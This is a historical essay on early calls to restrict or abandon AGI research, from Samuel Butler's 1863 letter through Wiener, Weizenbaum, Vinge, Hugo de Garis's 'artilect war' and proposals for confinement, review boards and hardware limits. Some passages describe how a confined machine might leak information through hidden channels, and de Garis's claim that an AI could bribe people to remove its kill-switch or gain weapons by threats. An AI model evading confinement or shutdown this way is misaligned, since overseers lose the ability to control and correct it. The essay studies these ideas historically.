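# Early opponents of building artificial general intelligence, and why few in the AI risk community followed them before 2015

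## What restricting AGI research meant before 2015

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including tasks new to it. Nobody had built one before 2015, but many who wrote about the idea thought such a machine might destroy humanity. Few of them asked that nobody build it, and those few published mostly between 2000 and 2013. They proposed measures ranging from expert review of research projects to ending the production of ever faster computers. Most of the writers who shared their fear rejected the stricter measures.

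The literature of the time shows this mismatch. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites eighteen works for the claim that AGI might kill ten million people or more, or end the species. Only four of them appear again in its discussion of abandoning the technology, and it cites one of those four, by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, for its prediction of a war over AGI. Earlier decades were similar. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute devoted to the danger, compiled a timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, writing as lukeprog (2012). Of its thirteen dated entries from 1863 to 1993, only the first includes anyone advising people to give up the machines.

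People trying to build AGI also thought it could do harm. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts to suppose that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). One group had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford. Most of its members did technical work, and they thought the field should aim at general intelligence directly. On average they put 24% on existential catastrophe, three times the figure from the most-cited AI researchers, and 53% on a good or extremely good outcome, which may be partly why they carried on. The sample was small (72 of 111 people replied).

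### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spellchecker, may beat people at one kind of task but is useless for anything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI 2014) explained AGI by comparing it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue could find a way to win from all sorts of chess positions, and an AGI would reach its goals just as dependably from all sorts of situations in the world.

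A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. Many writers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly, for a reason the British statistician I. J. Good gave in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now covers any rapid rise in machine ability caused by AI systems designing better ones.

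*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine early. Good worried about controlling it, but he treated control as a proviso and did not conclude that people should refrain from building it. In a passage that Burden (2023) quotes in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Good called the machine the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

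Later writers doubted that the machine would be docile, and their fear did not depend on it being malicious. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) argue in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that an intelligent machine will use every resource that helps it toward its goal unless the goal rules that out. People need the same matter and energy to live, so if the machine is much stronger, they lose the competition for them and die as a side effect.

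Sotala and Yampolskiy described two ways this might happen. In the slow one, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take the machines out of service. In the sudden one, AGIs multiply or improve within a few years or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy also explained why the sudden route might look slow at first. Suppose AI systems take over part of AI research, and the human part sets the pace. Cutting the human share from all of the work to half at most doubles the speed, which need not alarm anyone. Cutting it from half to one hundredth can multiply the speed by up to fifty (they wrote ninety-nine, but the arithmetic gives fifty). A rule that waited for visible danger could therefore come too late, so most of the proposals targeted research on machines that did not yet exist.

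### From confinement to a permanent ban

The mildest proposal, confinement, would let research continue but keep an AGI isolated from the outside world while people studied it. Yampolskiy's formal version forbids every exchange of information that the people in charge have not authorised, including exchange through hidden channels. Yampolskiy and Fox gave the example of a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist may ask the confined machine which to try first. The machine answers with one bit per option, which leaves little room for a concealed message, and a bad answer would delay the cure by about three years but not prevent it. However, isolation makes the machine less useful. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that a machine nobody could observe would be of no interest, and that observing it already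 lets information out. Sotala and Yampolskiy found something close to a consensus that such measures might gain some time with weaker AGIs but would be useless against a true superintelligence.

Project review restricts the people building AI. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted boards of AI experts to examine each research proposal before work began, as committees already did for medical experiments. The boards would approve a plan for sorting mail, but a plan that might grow into an AGI would face anything from supervision to a complete ban, so the boards could in principle impose several of the stronger measures themselves.

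Early opponents of AGI had limits on funding in mind as one measure. A public science agency might, for instance, fund work on spellchecking but reject a project aimed at general intelligence. This is cheap and needs no police, but a company with its own money could ignore it.

Limits on hardware, by contrast, do not require anyone to know who is researching what, because even secret projects need chips. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Anthony Berglas (2008) proposed limiting the production of more powerful computers to deny any AI the processing power it needs. The writer Gwern Branwen added that advanced chips come from a small number of very expensive factories, which are easy to regulate and hard to hide. But such a limit would also affect weather forecasters, film studios and everyone else who wants a faster computer.

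A moratorium is a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In the 1970s, molecular biologists observed one on recombinant DNA research, which splices together genetic material from different organisms. The most detailed proposal for AGI came from the lawyer Grant Wilson, who recommended an international treaty. Under the treaty, a body of experts would decide whether a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, governments would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it.

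Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that Weng and colleagues considered outlawing AGI either permanently or until society had found a way to settle conflicts between human and robot values. The second option is really a moratorium, since it would end once that condition was met. Either ban would need nearly every country to take part, because a single country that refused could go on to build AGI. Either would also need a definition of AGI that an inspector could apply. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt objected that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one had failed.

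| Restriction | Whom it holds back | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | The machine; its builders may carry on | The laboratory that runs it |
| Review of projects | Researchers whose plans might lead to AGI | A board of experts, with a university, funder or state behind it |
| Funding limits | Researchers who depend on the funder | The funder |
| Hardware limits | Everyone who wants a more powerful computer | Governments of the countries that make chips |
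| Moratorium | Developers of AGI, for a time | The scientists themselves, or states under a treaty |
| Permanent ban | Developers of AGI, for good | Every state where the work could go on |

The order is rough, because a hardware limit forbids no research but affects far more people than a moratorium on AGI would. Writers of the time called the strict end of the range "relinquishment", which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology because it seems too dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted both hardware limits and the outlawing of AGI as relinquishment, and put review boards and Wilson's treaty in the milder category of regulation.

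### A small community and a sceptical profession

The people who took the danger most seriously were few, and many of them knew each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The risk community, meaning the researchers and donors who treated AI as a possible cause of human extinction, grew around these two organisations and the online forum LessWrong. Burden's history describes the community's work before 2014 as largely theoretical. In 2013, Sotala presented the first comprehensive survey of the field in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. The survey covered every major kind of proposal in 82 pages, with a little over 250 references.

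This community did not begin by opposing AGI. According to Burden, the Singularity Institute set out to build a safe advanced AI itself, because such a system could do enormous good, and only later turned from hastening AI to making it safe. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion through research, education and conferences.

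Most AI researchers, meanwhile, thought AGI was far off. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results, report that 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Two years later the main American society for AI research, the AAAI, convened a panel of leading scientists on the field's long-term future. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

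The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, but its two chairs were careful to limit the comparison. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, and they met during a moratorium on their own research. AI scientists, by contrast, openly described the pace of their field's progress as somewhat disappointing. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no urgent need for action and that its members had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, alarmist.

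Opinion was already changing by the time of Müller and Bostrom's survey. Among the most-cited researchers who answered it, the median estimate was a 50% chance of a machine able to do most human jobs by 2050. Only 29 of the 100 responded, and those who found the question silly may well have been the ones who did not reply. Even so, 2050 was nearly four decades off, and very few people were working toward AGI as such. Müller and Bostrom call them a "small minority" of the field. No company was close to building AGI. According to Burden, the first systems that came anywhere near general purpose were the large language models of the following years.

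Under these conditions, a halt would have caused little disruption, since it would have stopped few projects and no products. But it would have been hard to obtain, because the authorities who would have had to order it took their advice on AI from a profession that believed there was nothing to halt.

### The dissenters

The writers who nevertheless argued for restriction, or whom readers later counted among its advocates, came to the subject from different directions.

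- Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested in a magazine article in 2000 that humanity might have to give up some research in AI, genetics and nanotechnology.
- Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, argued in 2003, in a book mainly about genetic engineering, for stopping AGI research.
- Hugo de Garis, who worked on AI himself, predicted in a book of 2005 that people would go to war over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than humans.
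- Anthony Berglas put an essay online in 2008 that asked for limits on computer production.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox proposed their review boards in a paper that grew out of a 2011 conference paper by Yampolskiy.
- James Barrat, a maker of documentary films, warned general readers in *Our Final Invention* (2013), which Brundage (2015) classed among the journalistic books on the subject.

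The early opponents had no organisation or common demand, and they did not all agree that the end of humanity would be bad. De Garis suggested that it might not matter on a cosmic scale. He forecast a conflict, Barrat urged caution, and McKibben and Berglas wanted something stopped. Yampolskiy and Fox were closer to the AI risk community than to the other opponents. Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, and their paper asked for more safety research as well as restrictions. When Yampolskiy and Sotala reviewed the whole range of proposals, they generally favoured regulation but dismissed relinquishment as not "a viable class of proposals".

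## First calls to stop or limit thinking machines, 1863 to 1993

### Samuel Butler's war on the machines

In June 1863 The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, the only entry in Muehlhauser's timeline that includes advice to give up the machines. Butler, an Englishman who later became a novelist, signed it "Cellarius". He had got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in the colony. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he published a dialogue about the theory in late 1862.

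Butler began by observing that machines had developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, while animals and plants had barely changed. He proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people determined which kinds survived, as natural selection does among animals. Watches, for instance, might replace clocks and drive them to extinction. Engineers kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to do for them what intellect had done for humans. Over the ages, he predicted, people would become the inferior race.

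Butler did not expect people to die out. He thought machines would need humans to build, feed and repair them, and so would treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs. Humanity, in his view, would probably be better off than in its present wild state. The machines would stay dependent until they could reproduce without help. Butler noted that people had an interest in making this possible, and that machines already helped to make other machines.

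Near the end, Butler called for "war to the death" against machines. He wanted people to destroy every one of them at once and return to their primeval condition. If anyone thought this was impossible, he replied, that only proved that humanity's servitude had already begun. This reasoning made his argument impossible to refute, but he had noticed a real difficulty: the more a society depends on a technology, the harder it is to give up.

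It is unclear how seriously Butler meant the letter. It jokes about a "fertile union between two steam engines" and their remote prospects of courtship and matrimony. It also recommends a war of extermination against the machines, a page after predicting that they would become people's masters and make them happier. Butler soon argued the other side as well. In "Lucubratio Ebria", another of the newspaper pieces collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he described machines as extra limbs that extend the human body.

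Butler reworked the letter as "The Book of the Machines" in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The people of Erewhon have read a learned treatise on the danger, fought a civil war over it and destroyed every machine less than 271 years old, a cutoff they reached through a series of compromises. Illness is a crime in Erewhon, and the law treats anyone who invents a new machine as if they had typhus. Darwin took offence, according to John Osborne's note on the letter for Dickinson College's House Divided website, although Butler denied in a preface to the second edition that he had meant to make fun of Darwin's theory. Butler seems to have found the evolutionary argument interesting and hard to refute, but he probably did not want anyone to act on it.

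### Norbert Wiener's warning

Ninety-seven years later, Norbert Wiener thought people had dismissed Butler too quickly. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always step in and correct it. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed the record of earlier games and adjusted how much weight it gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of play, it was clearly better than its programmer.

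Wiener worried about machines that act quickly and follow their instructions literally. He granted that people could in principle understand anything such a machine did, but they might understand it too late. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned strategy from war games might win on points but lose the country if its rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted. When people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, Wiener wrote, they "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

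He also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. Wiener thought the catastrophe Butler had foreseen was coming nearer as machines improved.

Still, Wiener did not ask anyone to stop. He believed in refusing some work, and in 1947 he had publicly declined to send one of his papers to a researcher working on guided missiles, but that was a personal refusal to help with one use. In the 1960 article, he rejected the "naive assumption" that faster use of new powers is always better and asked scientists to think as hard as they can about where their techniques may lead, but he proposed no limit on machines that learn.

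Others at the time were asking what scientists owed the public. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker predicted in 1968 that computers would transform life within decades, and worried about individual freedom under "the control of anonymous powers". *The history of digital ethics* (2025) recounts that he ended by demanding a Hippocratic oath for scientists. An oath would make this duty a matter of individual conscience, and the next critic saw it the same way.

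### Weizenbaum's case for leaving some work undone

Joseph Weizenbaum, another MIT professor, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should leave certain computing projects alone even if they could make them work. Ten years earlier, he had created the first chatbot, which played a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions (The Guardian, 2023). He was shocked that some practising psychiatrists believed it could grow into a nearly automatic form of therapy (quoted in the blog post *More from point of inflection*, 2021).

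He called some of these projects obscene. One was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, which he considered an attack on life itself. He also considered it obscene to replace a human being with a computer in any role that calls for respect, understanding and love. Psychotherapy was his main example, and he objected to computer judges on similar grounds.

Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to avoid projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. His example was speech recognition. He wrote that its chief sponsor, the US Defense Department, saw it as a long step toward an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use it for snooping. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he defended this prediction with a *New York Times* report from the previous August. The report said that the National Security Agency intercepted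 virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States, but not telephone calls, and used computers to sort it. Weizenbaum thought telephone calls were excepted for purely technical reasons, which automatic speech recognition would remove.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan summarized Weizenbaum's main argument in three steps. First, it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Second, computers can never fully understand human problems, because parts of human experience cannot be put into language. Therefore, people should not give computers tasks that require them to understand and empathize with human problems.

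Weizenbaum saw no way to put a bound on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that a computer gets its knowledge of the world in a different way from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien where certain human affairs are concerned. His objection to therapy by machine did not depend on the machine doing it badly. He remarked that lobotomy also "cures" some mental disorders, and that what matters is the harm that comes with the cure. He feared that patients who took their troubles to a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that human culture would suffer badly if that image of humanity spread.

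Weizenbaum's argument does not depend on anyone dying or on the machine being superhuman, which separates him from almost everyone who later wanted to restrict AGI. He also differed from them in his reluctance to involve the authorities. He said he was not asking others to adopt his criteria, only to have the courage to say no when an inner voice told them that an act was wrong. This did not reassure Buchanan, since nobody knows what another person's conscience says. He was more disturbed by a passage about recombinant DNA, in which Weizenbaum wondered why anyone should have to give reasons for stopping dangerous research. Buchanan asked how the public or its legislators could make an informed decision if scientists gave no reasons.

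### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, gave the angriest answer. He published a long review, *An Unreasonable Book*, in 1976 and a shorter one in Physics Today (1977), in which he accused Weizenbaum of "moralistic invective".

Parts of McCarthy's attack were mistaken or irrelevant. He first read the book as claiming that computers could not be made to reason as powerfully as humans, and Weizenbaum replied by quoting the sentence in which he had refused to set any such limit. In the Physics Today version, McCarthy dropped this reading and acknowledged that Weizenbaum put no limit on what computers could solve, except where the task required understanding humans. McCarthy also attributed the book to "new left" politics and a struggle over academic appointments at MIT. Even if he was right about the motives, that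 would not show that a therapy machine is harmless.

McCarthy did engage with Weizenbaum's argument about therapy. He saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people, and he compared Weizenbaum's unease to old religious objections to dissecting the human body. The Church had eventually decided that a doctor could study the body as a machine and still regard it as the temple of the soul. This is a good reply because it suggests that people can use a mechanical description for one purpose without adopting it for every purpose. Weizenbaum accepted that a surgeon has to take a detached view while operating, but he claimed that many surgeons end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. The two men disagreed about how such work changes people over the years, which is a factual question, and neither had much evidence.

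McCarthy's strongest objection was that Weizenbaum's criterion of obscenity was vague. In Physics Today he complained that Weizenbaum wanted to rule out certain hypotheses and experiments "not because they are dangerous or won't work" but because they were obscene, and in the longer review he feared that officials could make that word mean whatever they liked. Weizenbaum's response offers no test that another person could apply. His other criterion, irreversible and unforeseeable side effects, does concern danger, so McCarthy's complaint doesn't apply to it, but it is too broad. Buchanan, a far milder critic, pointed out that it would cover almost any research on energy, communication or transport interesting enough to be used in the next century.

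Buchanan preferred to make programs safer to rely on. He argued that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if the manager who uses it is willing to overrule it. He saw a similar view in Wiener, who in 1964 had recommended leaving to people what belonged to people and to computers what belonged to computers. These safeguards would have helped a hospital or a company a good deal in 1976, but they depend on the person in charge being able to follow the machine's reasoning in time, which Wiener had doubted in 1960.

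### Vernor Vinge on why a ban would fail

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the debate back to machines that might displace humanity, a prospect Hugo de Garis had also raised in a 1989 article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but did not share Good's hope that the machine would be docile. He wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that humanity's physical extinction was one possible result.

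One might expect a ban to follow. Vinge argued that a ban would fail, on these premises:

1. Superhuman intelligence is possible, and ordinary progress in computing leads toward it.
2. Every advance in automation along the way gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. Rivals want those advantages, and no law or custom holds all of them back.

Vinge argued that forbidding advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He said progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it.

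Vinge's argument against a ban in a single country is hard to answer, but his claim about all the world's governments is weaker. If every government were in deadly fear of the same machine, they would have a strong reason to agree on a ban and to inspect one another's laboratories and factories. Vinge did not examine what such an agreement could achieve. His premise about competitive advantage also fails at the last step, because a state has nothing to gain from being first to build a machine that it expects to destroy it. The race would continue only if some rivals thought the danger small, or if the fatal step looked like all the profitable ones before it.

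Vinge's wording suggests the second possibility, since he wrote of the advantage of *every* advance in automation. If each step brings an advantage and none is plainly the last safe one, there is no obvious place to stop. Anyone drafting a law would face the same difficulty if, as Goertzel and Pitt later objected, nobody can say where narrow AI ends and AGI begins.

Both sides of the later debate accepted that superhuman intelligence was possible. Writers who rejected restriction also adopted Vinge's claims that the technology would bring a competitive advantage and that no rule would bind every rival. They could do this without accepting his timetable, because a ban that some rivals can ignore is equally weak whether the technology is near or distant.

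Although Vinge called the outcome inevitable, he thought people could still influence how it began. He urged more work on using computers to amplify human intelligence, which he hoped would be safer than building a separate mind. He doubted that a superhuman machine could be kept confined, an objection that confinement proposals in the following decades would have to answer.

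## Hugo de Garis and the forecast of a war over superhuman machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, expected nearly every government to eventually ban superhuman machines, and he thought a war would follow anyway. Vinge, by contrast, thought competition would defeat any ban. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in AI Magazine, de Garis (1989) predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain within one generation, and that researchers would learn to use them in brainlike ways within two. He called for a world conference on whether people or machines should be the dominant species. He used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human.

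De Garis (2001) predicted that a war over whether to build artilects would kill billions of people late in the 21st century. He made the prediction in *The Artilect War*, the draft of a book he published in 2005, and presented a shorter version to other AGI researchers in a 2008 conference paper with the same title.

### Why people would fight over artilects

The 2008 paper begins by estimating how much computation matter can perform. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 10^4 connections, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits per second, for a total of 10^16 bits per second. Chip components had been shrinking for forty years, and de Garis expected them to reach the size of an atom by about 2020. An object that fits in the hand has about 10^24 atoms. If each stored one bit and could switch it in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the object would process roughly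 10^40 bits per second, or 10^24 times as many as a brain. A machine the size of an asteroid would process 10^36 times as many as a brain.

These figures measure raw speed, and de Garis admitted that speed is not intelligence. The best supercomputers of 2008 already came close to his figure for the brain's speed, and nobody thought they were intelligent. He expected neuroscientists to find the missing knowledge once molecule-sized robots could explore living brains.

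De Garis's reason for thinking artilects dangerous came from his work building "artificial brains" by what he called evolutionary engineering. In this method, a program generates many random variants of a circuit, tests them, keeps the best and mutates them again. The engineer looks only at the test score, so the circuit can become more complex than anything a person could design, but nobody understands how it works. De Garis concluded that nobody could promise an artilect would stay friendly, particularly if it kept mutating its own circuits. Testing it in the factory would not help, because a machine with human-level intelligence might become uncontrollable during the test.

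Readers of his early essays suggested simpler safeguards, and he answered them in the 2001 draft. One wanted a bomb inside each machine. De Garis replied that an intelligent machine would know about the bomb and might bribe someone to remove it, perhaps with a cure for cancer. If the intelligence belonged to a network, people would have to destroy the whole network to kill it, and millions of jobs might depend on that network by then. Another reader thought machines would be harmless if people never gave them the ability to fire weapons. De Garis answered that a machine could get control of weapons through bribes or threats. People could give a machine very little access to the world, but he asked why anyone would then build it. Chalmers later raised a similar objection to confinement.

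If nobody can rule out extermination, people have to decide whether to accept the risk. De Garis expected them to form three camps. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects, as a kind of religion and as the next step in evolution. "Terrans" would oppose this because the risk is zero only if artilects are never built. "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. He did not think the Cyborgs would bring peace, because a Terran would see an enhanced human as an artilect in disguise. A grain of sugar's worth of the new circuitry would have trillions of times the capacity of a brain.

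The Terrans would also have to act before artilects were built, because they might beat other humans in a war but would have no chance against artilects. De Garis therefore thought they would prefer to kill a few million Cosmists early to save billions of people. The Cosmists would read the Terrans' arguments, expect the attack and arm themselves.

The last step undermines the Terrans' reasoning. If the world has ten billion people and only their lives count, a purge that kills five million saves lives on average if it prevents a risk of extermination greater than 1 in 2,000. For a war that kills three billion, the risk must be greater than 30%. So once the Cosmists are armed, a Terran needs to be far more pessimistic about artilects to favour an attack. Someone who also counts all future generations would accept a lower threshold, but the attack would still have to work, and de Garis doubted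 that it would. He thought that new Cosmists would replace the dead ones, and that there might be several such wars until the Cosmists won.

Terran leaders who understood this would have good reason to look for a bargain. De Garis thought they would refuse one because they would tolerate no risk and because the two sides would hate each other. He offered little evidence for either claim and called his belief in a major war a "gut feeling".

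### A ban that ends in war

The 2001 draft describes how the conflict might develop. People buy household robots and notice that each model is cleverer than the last. Governments set up advisory boards, and extremists sabotage companies and assassinate their chiefs, but most people tolerate the machines as long as they hurt nobody. Then something goes wrong, such as a household robot poisoning its owners or soldier robots getting out of control. The public demands action, and the United Nations tries to ban artilects above a safe level of intelligence.

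In the scenario de Garis considered most probable, every country eventually adopts the ban, though some refuse at first. His example was Japan, which might depend on its robot industry and fear losing sales to Korea or China. The other states impose an embargo, and further accidents turn the public in the holdout countries against the industry.

This partly answers Vinge, since frightened governments do give up a profitable technology. The remaining difficulty is stopping individuals. If people could build an artilect in a basement, democracies would have to spy on their citizens to enforce the ban. De Garis imagined a few hundred Cosmists escaping to an asteroid, disguised as a mining company, where they would build artilects along with weapons better than any on Earth. When the Terrans found out, each side would threaten to annihilate the other. In the 2008 version, he moved the fighting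 to Earth. The Terrans seize a world government and begin a global purge, but the Cosmists are ready for it.

The asteroid story contradicts another part of the same draft. De Garis considered a happier ending, in which the Cosmists flee into space, build their artilects and leave humanity in peace. He thought this unlikely because billions of people on Earth would invent better technology than a small colony could, and would catch up with the colony. If so, the colony would probably not have better weapons either.

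The forecast also depends on "climbing time", de Garis's term for the period between the first signs of intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth. He accepted that if this took less than about five years, people would have no time to form camps and fight an artilect war, though they might still have to fight the artilects. He expected the climb to take at least ten years and probably decades, starting no earlier than about 2030, because the brain is so hard to understand.

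### How de Garis reached billions of deaths

De Garis called the result "gigadeath". He estimated the toll in a 2001 essay for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* He started from about 200 million political deaths in the 20th century from wars, purges and genocides, extended "the graph" to the late 21st century, and arrived at billions. In 2008 he gave the 20th-century total as 300 million, without explaining the change.

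Neither total can support the result, because a trend can't be drawn from a single number. The graph in the 2008 paper instead uses the death tolls of individual wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. A straight line from the Napoleonic Wars to the Second World War gives only about 100 to 200 million deaths for a war in 2090. To get billions, one has to assume that the toll of the worst wars grows by a constant percentage each year. The table shows what that assumption predicts for 2090, depending on which earlier war one compares with the Second World War. The Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that killed at least 20 million people by common estimates, is not on de Garis's graph.

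| Earlier war | Deaths in 2090 if the Second World War killed 50 million | Deaths in 2090 if it killed 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars (1 million, to 1815) | 3.9 billion | 17 billion |
| First World War (20 million, to 1918) | 6.9 billion | 570 billion |
| Taiping Rebellion (20 million, to 1864) | 0.3 billion | 1.8 billion |

Two of the six results exceed any plausible population of the Earth, and one is well under a billion, so the method can produce almost any number. It estimates only how many people would die if a major war took place, not how likely the war is.

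Still, the possibility of gigadeath does not depend on the graph. A large nuclear war could already kill an enormous number of people, directly and through famine, and weapons are unlikely to become less destructive by 2090. If two well-armed sides fought a war in which each believed that everything was at stake, billions of deaths would be possible. The claim that the two sides would fight is the doubtful part of the forecast.

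### A builder's warning

De Garis described himself as publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. When he wrote the essay, he was running a project in Brussels to build an artificial brain with nearly 100 million neurons, and by 2008 he was directing another in Xiamen, China. He wanted people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain and dreaded being known instead as the father of gigadeath.

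In the essay, de Garis wrote that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than never creating artilects, since one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. He admitted that this sounded monstrous. In the book draft he compared humans to the bacteria of three billion years ago. If a visitor from space had spared those bacteria by preventing them from ever evolving into larger creatures, nobody would have written Beethoven's Ninth Symphony. The analogy shows that a successor species might create things of great value, but not that this would justify killing billions of people, and de Garis was not sure that it would. Asked whether he would go on if he were certain that billions would die, he wrote that one side of him would and the other found the idea repulsive.

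De Garis wrote that it would be "premature" to end research on artificial brains, because for the next thirty years or so the machines would clean houses, teach children and make everyone richer. He wanted people to debate artilects early enough to ban them later if most people wished to. He is an odd fit among opponents of AGI, because he hoped humanity would choose to build artilects.

One reader warned him that horror stories about robots might provoke a ban on AI research, including his own. De Garis called this good advice and said he might tone down his warnings if public opinion became too negative. Another critic called him a "technoquack" and mocked his search for a Hollywood agent. He did help found a small film company, Artilect Productions, reasoning that far more people would watch a film than read his book. He therefore had reasons to present the danger as both dramatic and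 distant, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Engineered humans and military rivals

Others at the time predicted pre-emptive war over a new technology but drew different conclusions. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argued that human cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children, and that success would eventually produce a new species or subspecies, the "posthuman". Posthumans would probably regard ordinary people as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary people might see this coming and kill the posthumans first. The three lawyers thought this potential for genocide made species-altering experiments possible weapons of mass destruction.

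This is very close to the quarrel between Terrans and Cyborgs, but Annas and colleagues drafted a treaty that would require every state to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned or heritably modified embryo. No state could exempt itself from any part of the treaty. They wanted both acts to be international crimes. Anyone who wanted to go ahead would first have to get the law changed, and so would carry the burden of proof.

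A treaty suited human cloning, which Annas and colleagues wanted to ban, better than it suited the superhuman machines de Garis wrote about. Starting a pregnancy is a definite act that a court can recognise, but nobody had found a clear line between useful AI and AGI. Many governments had already condemned human cloning, and no large industry depended on it. Even so, Annas and colleagues called monitoring and enforcement perhaps the hardest part of a treaty and left the details for later.

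Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, objected to the treaty. *Humanism for personhood*, an article from the transhumanist think tank IEET, called opponents of such technology "human-racists" who insisted on "divine prohibitions". That misses their argument, which rested on human rights and medical safety. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answered more carefully, arguing that fears of posthumans were partly unfounded and that there were better responses to the real risks than broad bans on technology.

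Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, reached the danger of a first strike without any dispute over whether to build the machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy credit him with introducing the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, considered AGI together with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, he argued, because neither side could gain by attacking. Fully automated arms production would end it in several steps:

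1. A country could double its arsenal again and again at little cost, so any country that held back would be restraining itself artificially.
2. Whoever began the build-up first would gain a lead, so rivals would feel pressure to begin early.
3. Large forces would then face each other at close range at sea and in space, where the first to strike has the advantage.
4. Secret and untested weapons would leave each side unsure whether it could still retaliate, with less time to decide.

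Gubrud added that automation would reduce world trade, and with it the leading powers' shared interest in peace. This argument is stronger than de Garis's because it requires only ordinary governments that distrust one another, not fanatics or a machine with aims of its own. (The economist James Miller later raised the possibility of a nuclear first strike during a race to AGI.) The weak point of Gubrud's argument in 1997 was the assumption that self-copying factories would arrive within a few decades, although a military industry run by advanced AI would have a similar effect. Gubrud wanted an integrated international security system with arms control and inspections, not a ban on the research, and he acknowledged that this system would need unprecedented cooperation.

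### Reception, and the politics of 2026

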